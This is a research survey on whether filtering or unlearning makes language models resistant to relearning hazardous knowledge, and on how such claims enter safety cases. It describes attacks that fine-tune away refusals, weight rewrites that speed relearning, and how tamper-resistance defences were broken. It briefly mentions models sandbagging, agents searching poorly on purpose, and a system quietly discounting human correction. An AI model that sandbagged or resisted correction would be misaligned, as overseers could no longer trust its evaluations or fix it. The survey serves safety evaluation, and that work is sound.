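Zloczower and colleagues tested each model at 21 points during the attack, which gave them a curve of harmfulness against the amount of training. Suppose two models both reach a score of 0.3 after 1,000 updates, but one levelled off at 100 updates and the other only started to climb at 900. A test at the end alone would not distinguish them, although further training would probably help the attacker much more with the model that is still climbing. A curve also lets readers apply their own recovery threshold and budget.

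Zloczower and colleagues adopt a useful check from research on attacks against other kinds of AI model. The tester doubles the number of attack steps and sees whether the attack does any better. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Even a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a model cannot learn a task. Suppose an attacker trains the two-weight model with output $abx$ to make its output equal its input, with both weights starting at 0.001 and a step size of 0.1. The first 40 updates reduce the loss only from 0.500 to 0.498, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. The loss falls below 0.01 after 81 updates, but a tester who stopped at 40 might conclude that the model could not learn the task. An attacker who first sets both weights to 0.3 needs only 21 updates to reach the same loss.

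A curve from one long run can also overstate the cost of a short attack. In these experiments, the step size rose gradually from zero over the first 337 updates. Someone who planned to make only 300 updates would probably use larger steps from the start and recover more of the knowledge. Testers have to design a separate attack for each budget to find the least cost.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow learning

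Rosati and colleagues prove that missing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will recover it slowly. A natural defence of filtering assumes that it does. Stephen Casper's comment in the University of Oxford announcement, that the filtered model had "no basis" for acquiring dangerous capabilities, seems to rest on this assumption.

The two-weight model learns its task in one update from $a = 0$, $b = 1$, but the same learner needs five updates from $a = 0$, $b = 0.1$ to bring the loss below 0.01. Before training, both versions always output zero and hold no information about the task. An attacker can likewise rewrite a language model's weights before training to make it learn faster without changing its outputs. A guarantee about relearning therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning version the attacker can reach.

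The effect can be large in small models. Rosati and colleagues made a small text classifier forget two categories of news. Relearning them took 280 updates, but only 25 after they rewrote the classifier's weights without changing its outputs. This was a single pair of runs. In another experiment, they built fourteen versions of a news classifier that all gave the same output for every article. The fastest typically recovered after one update and a slower one after 306, and several did not recover within 500. In all but one version, a larger step size would have removed the delay. The exception had a gradient of exactly zero, so the learner could not change it.

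The order of the training data can also change how fast a model relearns, even when the information in its weights stays the same. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is its single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero. Most of its training examples are harmless and have a target of 0. One is harmful and has a target $Y$, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each update moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the current target. With $T$ examples in total, and the harmful one at position $i$ counting from zero, the weight ends at

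$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^{T-i-1}\,Y$$

With ten examples and $\eta = 0.5$, the weight ends at $0.5Y$ if the harmful example comes last. If it comes first, the nine harmless examples each halve its effect, and the weight ends at about $0.001Y$. The sign of the weight reveals $Y$ in both cases, so the two models contain the same one bit of information.

Relearning speed can depend on when the harmful example appeared in training. Fine-tuning on the example with a step size of 0.1 brings the loss below 0.01 in 12 updates if it came last, and in 19 if it came first. A model never trained on the example also needs 19, so the number of updates wouldn't show that a model whose training began with it had kept any trace of it.

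A better learner who knew how the model had been trained could use the trace by reading the sign of the weight and immediately setting it to 1 or −1, without having the harmful example. This would not work on a model that had never seen the example. Removing information does help, because the attacker must then get the missing bits from somewhere else, but it sets no useful minimum on the number of updates needed.

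The formal argument uses the one-weight model, which recovers in a single update although it holds no information about the answers. The right answer is always the input itself, so the model lacks only the correct value for its weight. Any minimum number of updates that applies to every model without information must also apply to this one, so that minimum can't be greater than one.

A language model trained without virology data resembles this toy model in that it still has the general biology on which virology can build. But it lacks a great many facts, while the toy model lacks one number, so the proof doesn't show that the language model would also learn quickly.

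### The dispute over the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They took the unfiltered and strictly filtered models as released, then rewrote the filtered one to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's outputs. They fine-tuned each version three times on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, with 293 updates per run, and kept 100 questions for testing.

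| Model | Median updates to first reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on the training questions | Final accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

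On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model's weights closed its gap in learning speed with the unfiltered model, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. In their introduction, the researchers call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights were written and suggest that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". In their discussion, they make the milder claim that the result limits what one can certify from missing information, and they accept that filtering may still slow an attack.

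The evidence fits the milder conclusion better. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 6 on the 100 test questions, which measure knowledge better than questions the model has just trained on. With so few questions and only three runs, the remaining 6 points could be due to chance, but the result doesn't show that the gap has closed.

The comparison is also uneven because the researchers sped up only the filtered model. Relearning cost depends on the fastest-learning version of each model, so the comparison should use those versions. If the unfiltered model could also learn faster, the gap might open again. Slowing down the unfiltered model shows that a model can look resistant without any filtering, but not how much resistance filtering provides.

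The attack also used only plain gradient descent with one step size. The usual training methods for language models adjust the step for each weight separately, so the same rewriting might matter less or more with them. A pass was only 293 updates with four questions each, compared with 10,000 steps in the original attack.

Training on WMDP's own questions may have taught the models shortcuts rather than biology. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores about as well as the filtered model did as released. General practice with multiple-choice questions is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 98,764 other multiple-choice documents, scores on the hard-to-guess biology questions rose by only about two points. But those documents would not have taught shortcuts specific to WMDP. An attacker may also lack similar material,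 since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

Other studies suggest that filtering does slow ordinary fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford's filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as much fine-tuning as their RMU model, even with the best step size for each. In tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, the filtered model needed about 126 updates at the largest step size, while models treated with various unlearning methods needed 20 to 66. The unlearned models were versions of Llama, not of the *Deep Ignorance* model, so the comparison is rough. Neither team first rewrote the weights to speed up learning.

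Filtering therefore seems to have a real advantage over unlearning against ordinary attacks, but the advantage may be well below the more than tenfold estimate from O'Brien and colleagues. They do not seem to have replied publicly to the criticism. A better test would rewrite both models to learn as fast as possible, try several training methods, and continue training until the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on new questions that are hard to guess.

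### What could support a lower bound

A lower bound has to hold for learners that nobody has tried. For arbitrary facts, counting the missing bits gives a lower bound, but it is very low and doesn't measure compute or time. Bounds on the number of updates need assumptions about how the attacker trains.

Even with such assumptions, it is easy to prove a minimum on the attacker's progress per update when the defence needs a maximum. Some defences shape the loss so that it curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the argument for them uses a standard result about gradient descent. Let $\kappa$ be the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With a suitable step size, each update reduces the squared distance to the best weights by at least a fraction $1/\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.1% per update, but the actual reduction may be larger.

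Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that actual progress can be much faster than this minimum. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + 1000v^2)$ has a $\kappa$ of 1,000, but from $u = 0$, $v = 1$, one update with a step size of 0.001 brings it to zero.

They also prove a lower bound on the remaining loss, which is the kind of bound a safety claim needs. After $t$ updates, the remaining loss is at least $(1 - 1/\kappa)^{3t}$ times the loss the attacker had to remove, minus a term that grows with the gradients along the way. This guarantees slow learning only if $\kappa$ is large and the gradients stay small throughout. The printed formula fails on the example above because it leaves out the gradient at the first update, but including that gradient fixes it. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in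 every direction, like a single bowl. Language models do not have such simple losses, and an attacker can use another training method.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose a defence that rewrites the weights so that the outputs hardly change but ordinary training becomes unstable unless the steps are too small to be useful. At strong settings, training broke down at every step size they tried, and three more sophisticated training methods also failed. But they prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defence inflates the relevant values in the weights by a factor of a million, a model six times as large can reduce that factor to about ten. The same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The method could still prevent accidental misuse, which the researchers treat separately from attacks by motivated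 people.

Other guarantees restrict the attacker more directly. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that some of the model's weights stay protected after release and the attacker can change only the rest. This assumption may suit a provider that can enforce it, but anyone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can change all its weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) trains a model against simulated attacks. It proves a limit on the error in the approximate gradients used in this training, but the limit loosens as the real attack runs longer than the simulated one.

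Without a proof that covers realistic attackers, the best available evidence is a wide search that fails to find a method needing less training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied only the step size and defeated every earlier defence against relearning that they tested. A serious search would also vary the training method, the data, the batch size and the form of the starting weights. Testers should report how the fewest updates needed changed as the search widened. If the number fell from 4,000 after ten attempts to 900 after fifty and 880 after two hundred, further attempts of the same kind would probably reduce it only slightly. But the search could still miss a different kind of idea, such as the rewriting that sped up the filtered model, which no search over step sizes would have found.

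Agreement among independent teams is useful if they try different methods. Two teams that run the same training program with the same settings may agree only because they share its weaknesses. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on two defences, where changing details such as the random seed, the training program or the data overturned the original conclusions. A team that tries to break another team's safeguard and reports both its failed and successful attempts therefore provides better evidence than one that repeats the original test.

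Independent testing has so far shown that the *Deep Ignorance* models need fewer updates to relearn than previously known. The filtered model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions after about 126 updates, so a developer who used that score as the recovery threshold could no longer claim that relearning takes thousands of updates.

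## What a claim of inability can rest on when agents learn

A developer who wants to release a filtered or unlearned model has to turn its measured relearning cost into an argument that the release is safe, which engineers call a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use under particular conditions. The developer has to define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

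Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control) or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). For an AI system, an inability argument claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Clymer and colleagues give the argument six premises:

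1. A red team, which plays the part of the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for those strategies. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
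4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the proxy tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window (the period that the safety case covers).
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies, compared with the users and the system.

Clymer and colleagues think this argument can be strong for weak systems, but they don't expect it to last. A system that could do half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably be able to do some of the dangerous things too.

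### Staying incapable while learning

For a model with knowledge removed, most of the difficulty lies in the fifth premise, that the system will stay incapable. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that can't help anyone develop a biological weapon when it is released, but might infer the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If the weights are open, someone could also train it to help with weapons development. They suggest that developers monitor the system's abilities after release, or forecast them from the compute used in training, and show that the system is still far from the dangerous ability. Monitoring helps only if the weights are secure, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

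Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety, and they propose measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a system can do only the easiest version, the margin is large. This works well for a model that is weak in general, because it would need a lot of training to get from the easy version to the hard one. It can mislead for a filtered model, which may fail both versions because it lacks the same few facts, and may pass both once it learns them. It can mislead even more for an unlearned model, since a model treated with RMU can score no better than guessing and recover within a few updates. A model can therefore show a large margin on these tests but need little training to relearn the dangerous task.

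Removal also makes the third premise ambiguous unless the amount of fine-tuning is specified. Clymer and colleagues want developers to check whether they can "quickly" fine-tune a system to do the proxy tasks, since success would reveal hidden abilities. Too little fine-tuning may leave suppressed knowledge hidden, but enough will teach the system the subject even if it never knew it. Whether a filtered model "fails even after fine-tuning" therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the tester does. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning among their examples of control arguments, which seems the right place for it.

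### Tests of a fixed model

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at GovAI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, gives the most detailed plan for an inability argument. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then tests the system on at least the easiest risk models, because a system that is no help with those is unlikely to be much help with harder ones.

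The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must find a string of text hidden in a target system. Evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI system. They then repeat the tests with the AI system, either alone or helping a person. If a non-expert with AI help still does worse than an apprentice, the developer can claim that the system does not raise non-experts to the level of apprentices.

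These results describe the model as it was on the day of the test. The template has no separate claim that the system will stay incapable as it learns. To handle later changes, the developer monitors attacks and the system's use, and prepares protocols for revising the safety case and for quickly taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, that monitoring might miss what people do with an open model, and that companies have strong reasons not to shut a product down.

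This approach suits a model whose weights stay the same between releases, as most do. Even then, the system around the model can change. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI, 2026) lists several ways in which a system can improve without a better base model. Users can let it compute for longer, build better agent software around it, or give it data that the developer never had. The paper also lists continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge during use, as a problem that may become prominent. A model that was safe when tested could then become unsafe without anyone intending it.

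### A claim with a budget

For a system that can learn, the inability claim needs to say how much learning it allows. It could take this form:

> With tools T, sources D and at most B of a stated resource, the system will not reach threshold S within window W.

For example, a developer might claim that an agent will not score above 40% on a set of unpublished questions within 30 days if it has a calculator, a licensed library and no web access, and is trained on at most 50,000 tokens from the forget domain. According to the 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, developers increasingly ask a similar question about what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

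The claim follows from two others:

$$\tau^{S}(T, D) > B \qquad \text{and} \qquad b(W) \le B$$

$\tau^{S}(T, D)$ is the least amount of the resource needed to bring the system to the threshold with those tools and sources, and $b(W)$ is the amount that anyone actually uses during the window. The left inequality is a lower bound on the amount needed to relearn. The right inequality is a claim about how people will use the system, which no experiment on the model can establish.

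The threshold S is only useful if a system that scores below it cannot cause the harm, so the proxy task should be easier than the dangerous one. Developers can often judge this from people, since a person who can carry out a complex attack can nearly always do the basic exercises. But an agent that learns could pick up one dangerous procedure from a document and still fail a test of general skill. The reverse can also happen. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model reached the recovery threshold for medical text while remaining no better at medical questions.

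Another reason a credible lower bound on relearning cost is hard to get is that attackers may have better sources D than evaluators do. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues note that a government may hold a private database of software flaws that evaluators cannot use in their tests. The 2026 paper cites evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A lower bound established with public documents may not hold for an attacker with better ones, so the developer has to explain why the attackers in question won't have them.

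Whether a developer can limit or observe B depends mainly on who holds the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can count training tokens and tool calls, and can stop the system before it reaches the limit. The argument then depends on a restriction, so in Clymer and colleagues' terms it becomes partly a control argument. If the weights are open, nobody can count users' tokens and tool calls, so the developer has to set B at the most that any plausible attacker could use. The window W also has no natural end, since people can keep the weights indefinitely and train them with whatever methods and data appear later.

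The test also has to bring out the system's best performance. Even a minor formatting fault can hide an ability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing dollar signs from a model's answers before scoring them, so that the formatting would not make the model look less capable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. They thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, but a developer cannot assume the same of later models.

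Poor effort is a particular problem when relearning is measured in interaction steps. In fine-tuning, the training program determines how the weights change, but an agent that learns through searches and notes chooses what to look up and write down. If it does this badly, whether from habit or on purpose, relearning will appear to require more steps than it does. Chen and colleagues' agent, for example, did not always search until the researchers told it to.

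### A thousand agents that share what they learn

The following calculation illustrates why the claim has to cover the whole system rather than one agent, but it is not a forecast. Suppose an agent comes across 1,000 tokens of forget-domain text a day in its ordinary work, and its model trains on them. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with 1.03 billion weights, relearning took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, and 2.09 million when the researchers had also suppressed the subject during pretraining.

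| | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |
| One agent | 100 days | 2,090 days |
| 1,000 agents training one shared model | 2.4 hours | About 2 days |

Suppression makes relearning take about 20 times as long, but pooling cuts that time by a factor of 1,000. A developer who tested one agent for a month would see no recovery in either model.

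The calculation leaves out several complications. In the experiment, the attacker chose the best step size and trained on 40,960 tokens per update. A single agent would need 41 days to collect that much text, and training on smaller amounts each day might work better or worse. The calculation also assumes that the model forgets nothing between updates, that the agents' other training doesn't affect recovery, that combining their text takes no time, and that no two agents collect the same text. If only one token in ten were new, recovery would take ten times as long. The model is also very small, and its recovery threshold measures how well it predicts medical articles, not how well it can apply medical knowledge.

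The delay comes entirely from how slowly the agents encounter the text. By the formula used earlier for training costs, one H100 could train this model on all 2.09 million tokens in under a minute. Someone who set out to restore the knowledge would not wait for the agents to come across the text, so the illustration applies to a system that relearns a subject by accident.

Some commercial products already learn from many users at once. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on whether users accept its suggestions, and each cycle of release, data collection and retraining takes one and a half to two hours. If the 1,000 agents updated their shared model on that schedule, the filtered version would reach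 the threshold during the second cycle.

The same calculation can also give a safe limit. To keep 1,000 agents below a total of 0.10 million tokens over a 30-day window, the developer would have to limit the group to about 3,300 tokens a day, or roughly three per agent. With suppression, the limit would be about 70 tokens per agent. Since a single sentence of a scientific paper can be longer than three tokens, a limit that low in practice means no training on the subject. The developer would also have to prevent the agents from pooling what they know in ways that need no training, such as shared notes.

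### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

An open-weight developer cannot enforce a limit, but it can spend a large budget on attacking the model before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for the open-weight model gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

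The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser and at cybersecurity with a terminal. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

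After this training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. It also remained below o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model had not reached the High capability level in either field, and that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

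This study comes close to testing a budgeted claim because it specifies the attacker's tools, data, budget and threshold. But it sets no time window, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. In biology, gpt-oss was also close to the threshold, since it was level with o3 and OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

The choice of training method is a further weakness. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, as the best basis for an inability claim. They think a failure of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model happens to make. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and tried supervised fine-tuning only briefly, in cybersecurity, where it did little. A more thorough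 trial of both methods would have made their negative result stronger, although reinforcement learning had improved a great deal by 2025 and OpenAI was better at it than almost any attacker would be.

The study provides little evidence about how well removal works. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The model's general limits, rather than the absence of particular documents, therefore seem to have determined how far the attack got.

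Later releases have followed this example to different degrees. Thinking Machines, an AI company, fine-tuned versions of its open-weight Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before releasing the originals. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions were no more useful than existing open models on tests related to weapons and hacking. Its description of the fine-tuning mentions only training against refusals. Such a test measures the knowledge a model already has, but not how quickly it could learn a subject it lacks.

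*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) leaves out malicious fine-tuning, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert language model developer. That assumption looks weak now that coding agents can do much of the fine-tuning work, as in GovAI's attempt to restore Evo 2. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who only give a model inputs and read its outputs can't assess the risk from modified versions, and recommends worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning.

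The conclusion about Inkling also differs from a claim of inability, because Thinking Machines argues that the release adds little to the risk from models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues make a similar argument for gpt-oss alongside their comparison with o3. This can be a good reason to release a model, but the argument holds even if every model in the comparison is dangerous. If each developer goes slightly beyond the last release, the total risk can also grow a lot without any single release standing out. Thinking Machines says a finding of no advance is important but not sufficient.

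### Limits, alarms and retests

A company that keeps the weights can base its claim of inability on what it does after release. The simplest measure is to stop the system from learning by freezing the weights, deleting the agent's notes after each task, and giving it only approved sources. A less drastic option is to let each customer's agent keep its own notes but prevent agents from pooling them. Thinking Machines recommends offering hosted fine-tuning before open release, because the company can watch what customers do and withdraw their access.

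If the company wants the system to keep learning, it can screen the text before training. Suppose a classifier removes 90% of the forget-domain tokens that the 1,000 agents collect. In the illustration, recovery after filtering alone then takes one day instead of 2.4 hours, and with suppression it takes about 21 days. If the classifier removes 99%, these times rise to 10 days and 209 days. Screening and suppression work well together here because each multiplies the recovery time.

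However, screening can miss what an agent learns from its own experiments, which produce no document for the classifier to recognise, or what it pieces together from texts that are harmless on their own. The developer therefore also has to test what the system can do. After each update, it could test a copy of the system on forget-domain questions that the agents have never seen. It could also read the agents' shared notes, which are easier to inspect than changes in the weights.

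The time between tests has to be shorter than the time the system needs to become dangerous. Suppose an alarm goes off at a score of 40%, the danger threshold is 60%, and moving from 40% to 60% takes at least 400,000 forget-domain tokens. If the agents take in a million such tokens a day, the company could have as little as 9.6 hours to run the test, understand the result and stop the training. Monthly tests would miss that window, and so would a test that took a day to score. Because 400,000 is itself an uncertain lower bound on the tokens needed to relearn, the company would be wise to set the alarm well below 40%.

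Buhl and colleagues recommend reviewing a safety case at regular intervals, and whenever something happens that could undermine it, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards or a marked improvement in the software built on the model. Their sketch of a safety case also includes a buffer that allows for a year of improvements to prompts and agent software, and for further training with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Once the system exceeds either limit, the developer must write a new safety case.

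That buffer would be very hard for a filtered model to meet. In the experiments that measured recovery, attackers restored filtered models with at most about 5% of the pretraining compute and often well under 1%. If the buffer allows training on forget-domain text, all those models would reach the threshold within the buffer. Their developers would have to argue that attackers could not get the text, or that the company could stop them from using it.

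For open-weight models, all of this has to happen before release. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of these models should set their capability alarms more conservatively, because they cannot use access controls to limit the risk later. Developers cannot recall the weights after release, but a retest can still warn people who defend against attacks and inform decisions about the next model.

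### Whether inability claims will last

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to serve for early safety cases but not to be their main focus in the long run. Once systems cross the thresholds for dangerous abilities, developers have to argue that safeguards will hold or that the system will not misuse what it can do. OpenAI's recent releases fit this prediction. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. In August, OpenAI still placed GPT-5.6 Sol and a specialised cybersecurity version below "Critical", its highest level, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September, describes it as the company's first model to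 reach Critical in cybersecurity.

Developers still make inability claims about less capable models and about some abilities of the leading ones. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes its open-weight model as having a "Limited" effect on four kinds of risk: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The July claim about self-improvement is particularly relevant to relearning because a system good at AI research could design its own training runs and find cheaper ways to learn a missing subject. A developer that could no longer make that claim would also have to lower its estimates of relearning cost.

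Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers use safety cases. They say the AI literature concentrates on the moment of release and treats a system as safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one part of the evidence. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and maintain it until the system is retired. They single out Clymer and colleagues' "deployment window" as too narrow.

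This criticism doesn't apply equally to all of the literature, since Buhl and colleagues briefly describe the safety case as a living document. It still suggests a better role for filtering, as one of several reasons to think the system safe, so that the case would not fail merely because someone could eventually undo the filtering. In a safety case that covers the whole life of a system, the developer would explain what the filter removed, how much it missed, how the cost of relearning changed during training and which later updates could reverse the filter's effect.

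Behdin and colleagues argue that a system that gets useful feedback should keep learning after it goes into use, because in most real settings the world changes and is too complex for any training run to cover. They accept that a fixed system is enough for a small problem such as draughts, which a program has completely solved. Cursor Tab's online training reduced the number of suggestions it showed by 21% and raised the share that users accepted by 28%. The ride-sharing company Lyft earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue from a matching system that learns as it runs. Lyft's engineers nonetheless admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials before using it worldwide.

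The safety argument for a fixed model is that its test results remain applicable because its weights don't change. For a hazardous subject, this seems to outweigh the benefits of continual learning, especially as a company can let a system learn about users' code or travel without letting it train on virology. Preventing learning on every subject would be harder to justify commercially, and an agent could still look things up.

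Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, raise a different problem with systems that can change how they learn. They argue that a test certifies such a system's behaviour only at the time of testing, and that the system must also remain "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it later. In their example, a system that learns from both task success and human correction could gradually give correction less weight while appearing as competent as before. They propose checks that each change must pass before the system adopts it, and audits of how the system would respond to corrections.

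The proposal conflicts to some extent with tamper resistance. Learning should be difficult if a developer wants a system to stay ignorant of a subject, but easy if the developer wants to correct its mistakes. The two aims are compatible if the difficulty is confined to the forget domain, as it is when the developer filters out documents and controls the later training data. A defence that makes all retraining unstable would also hinder people trying to fix the system.
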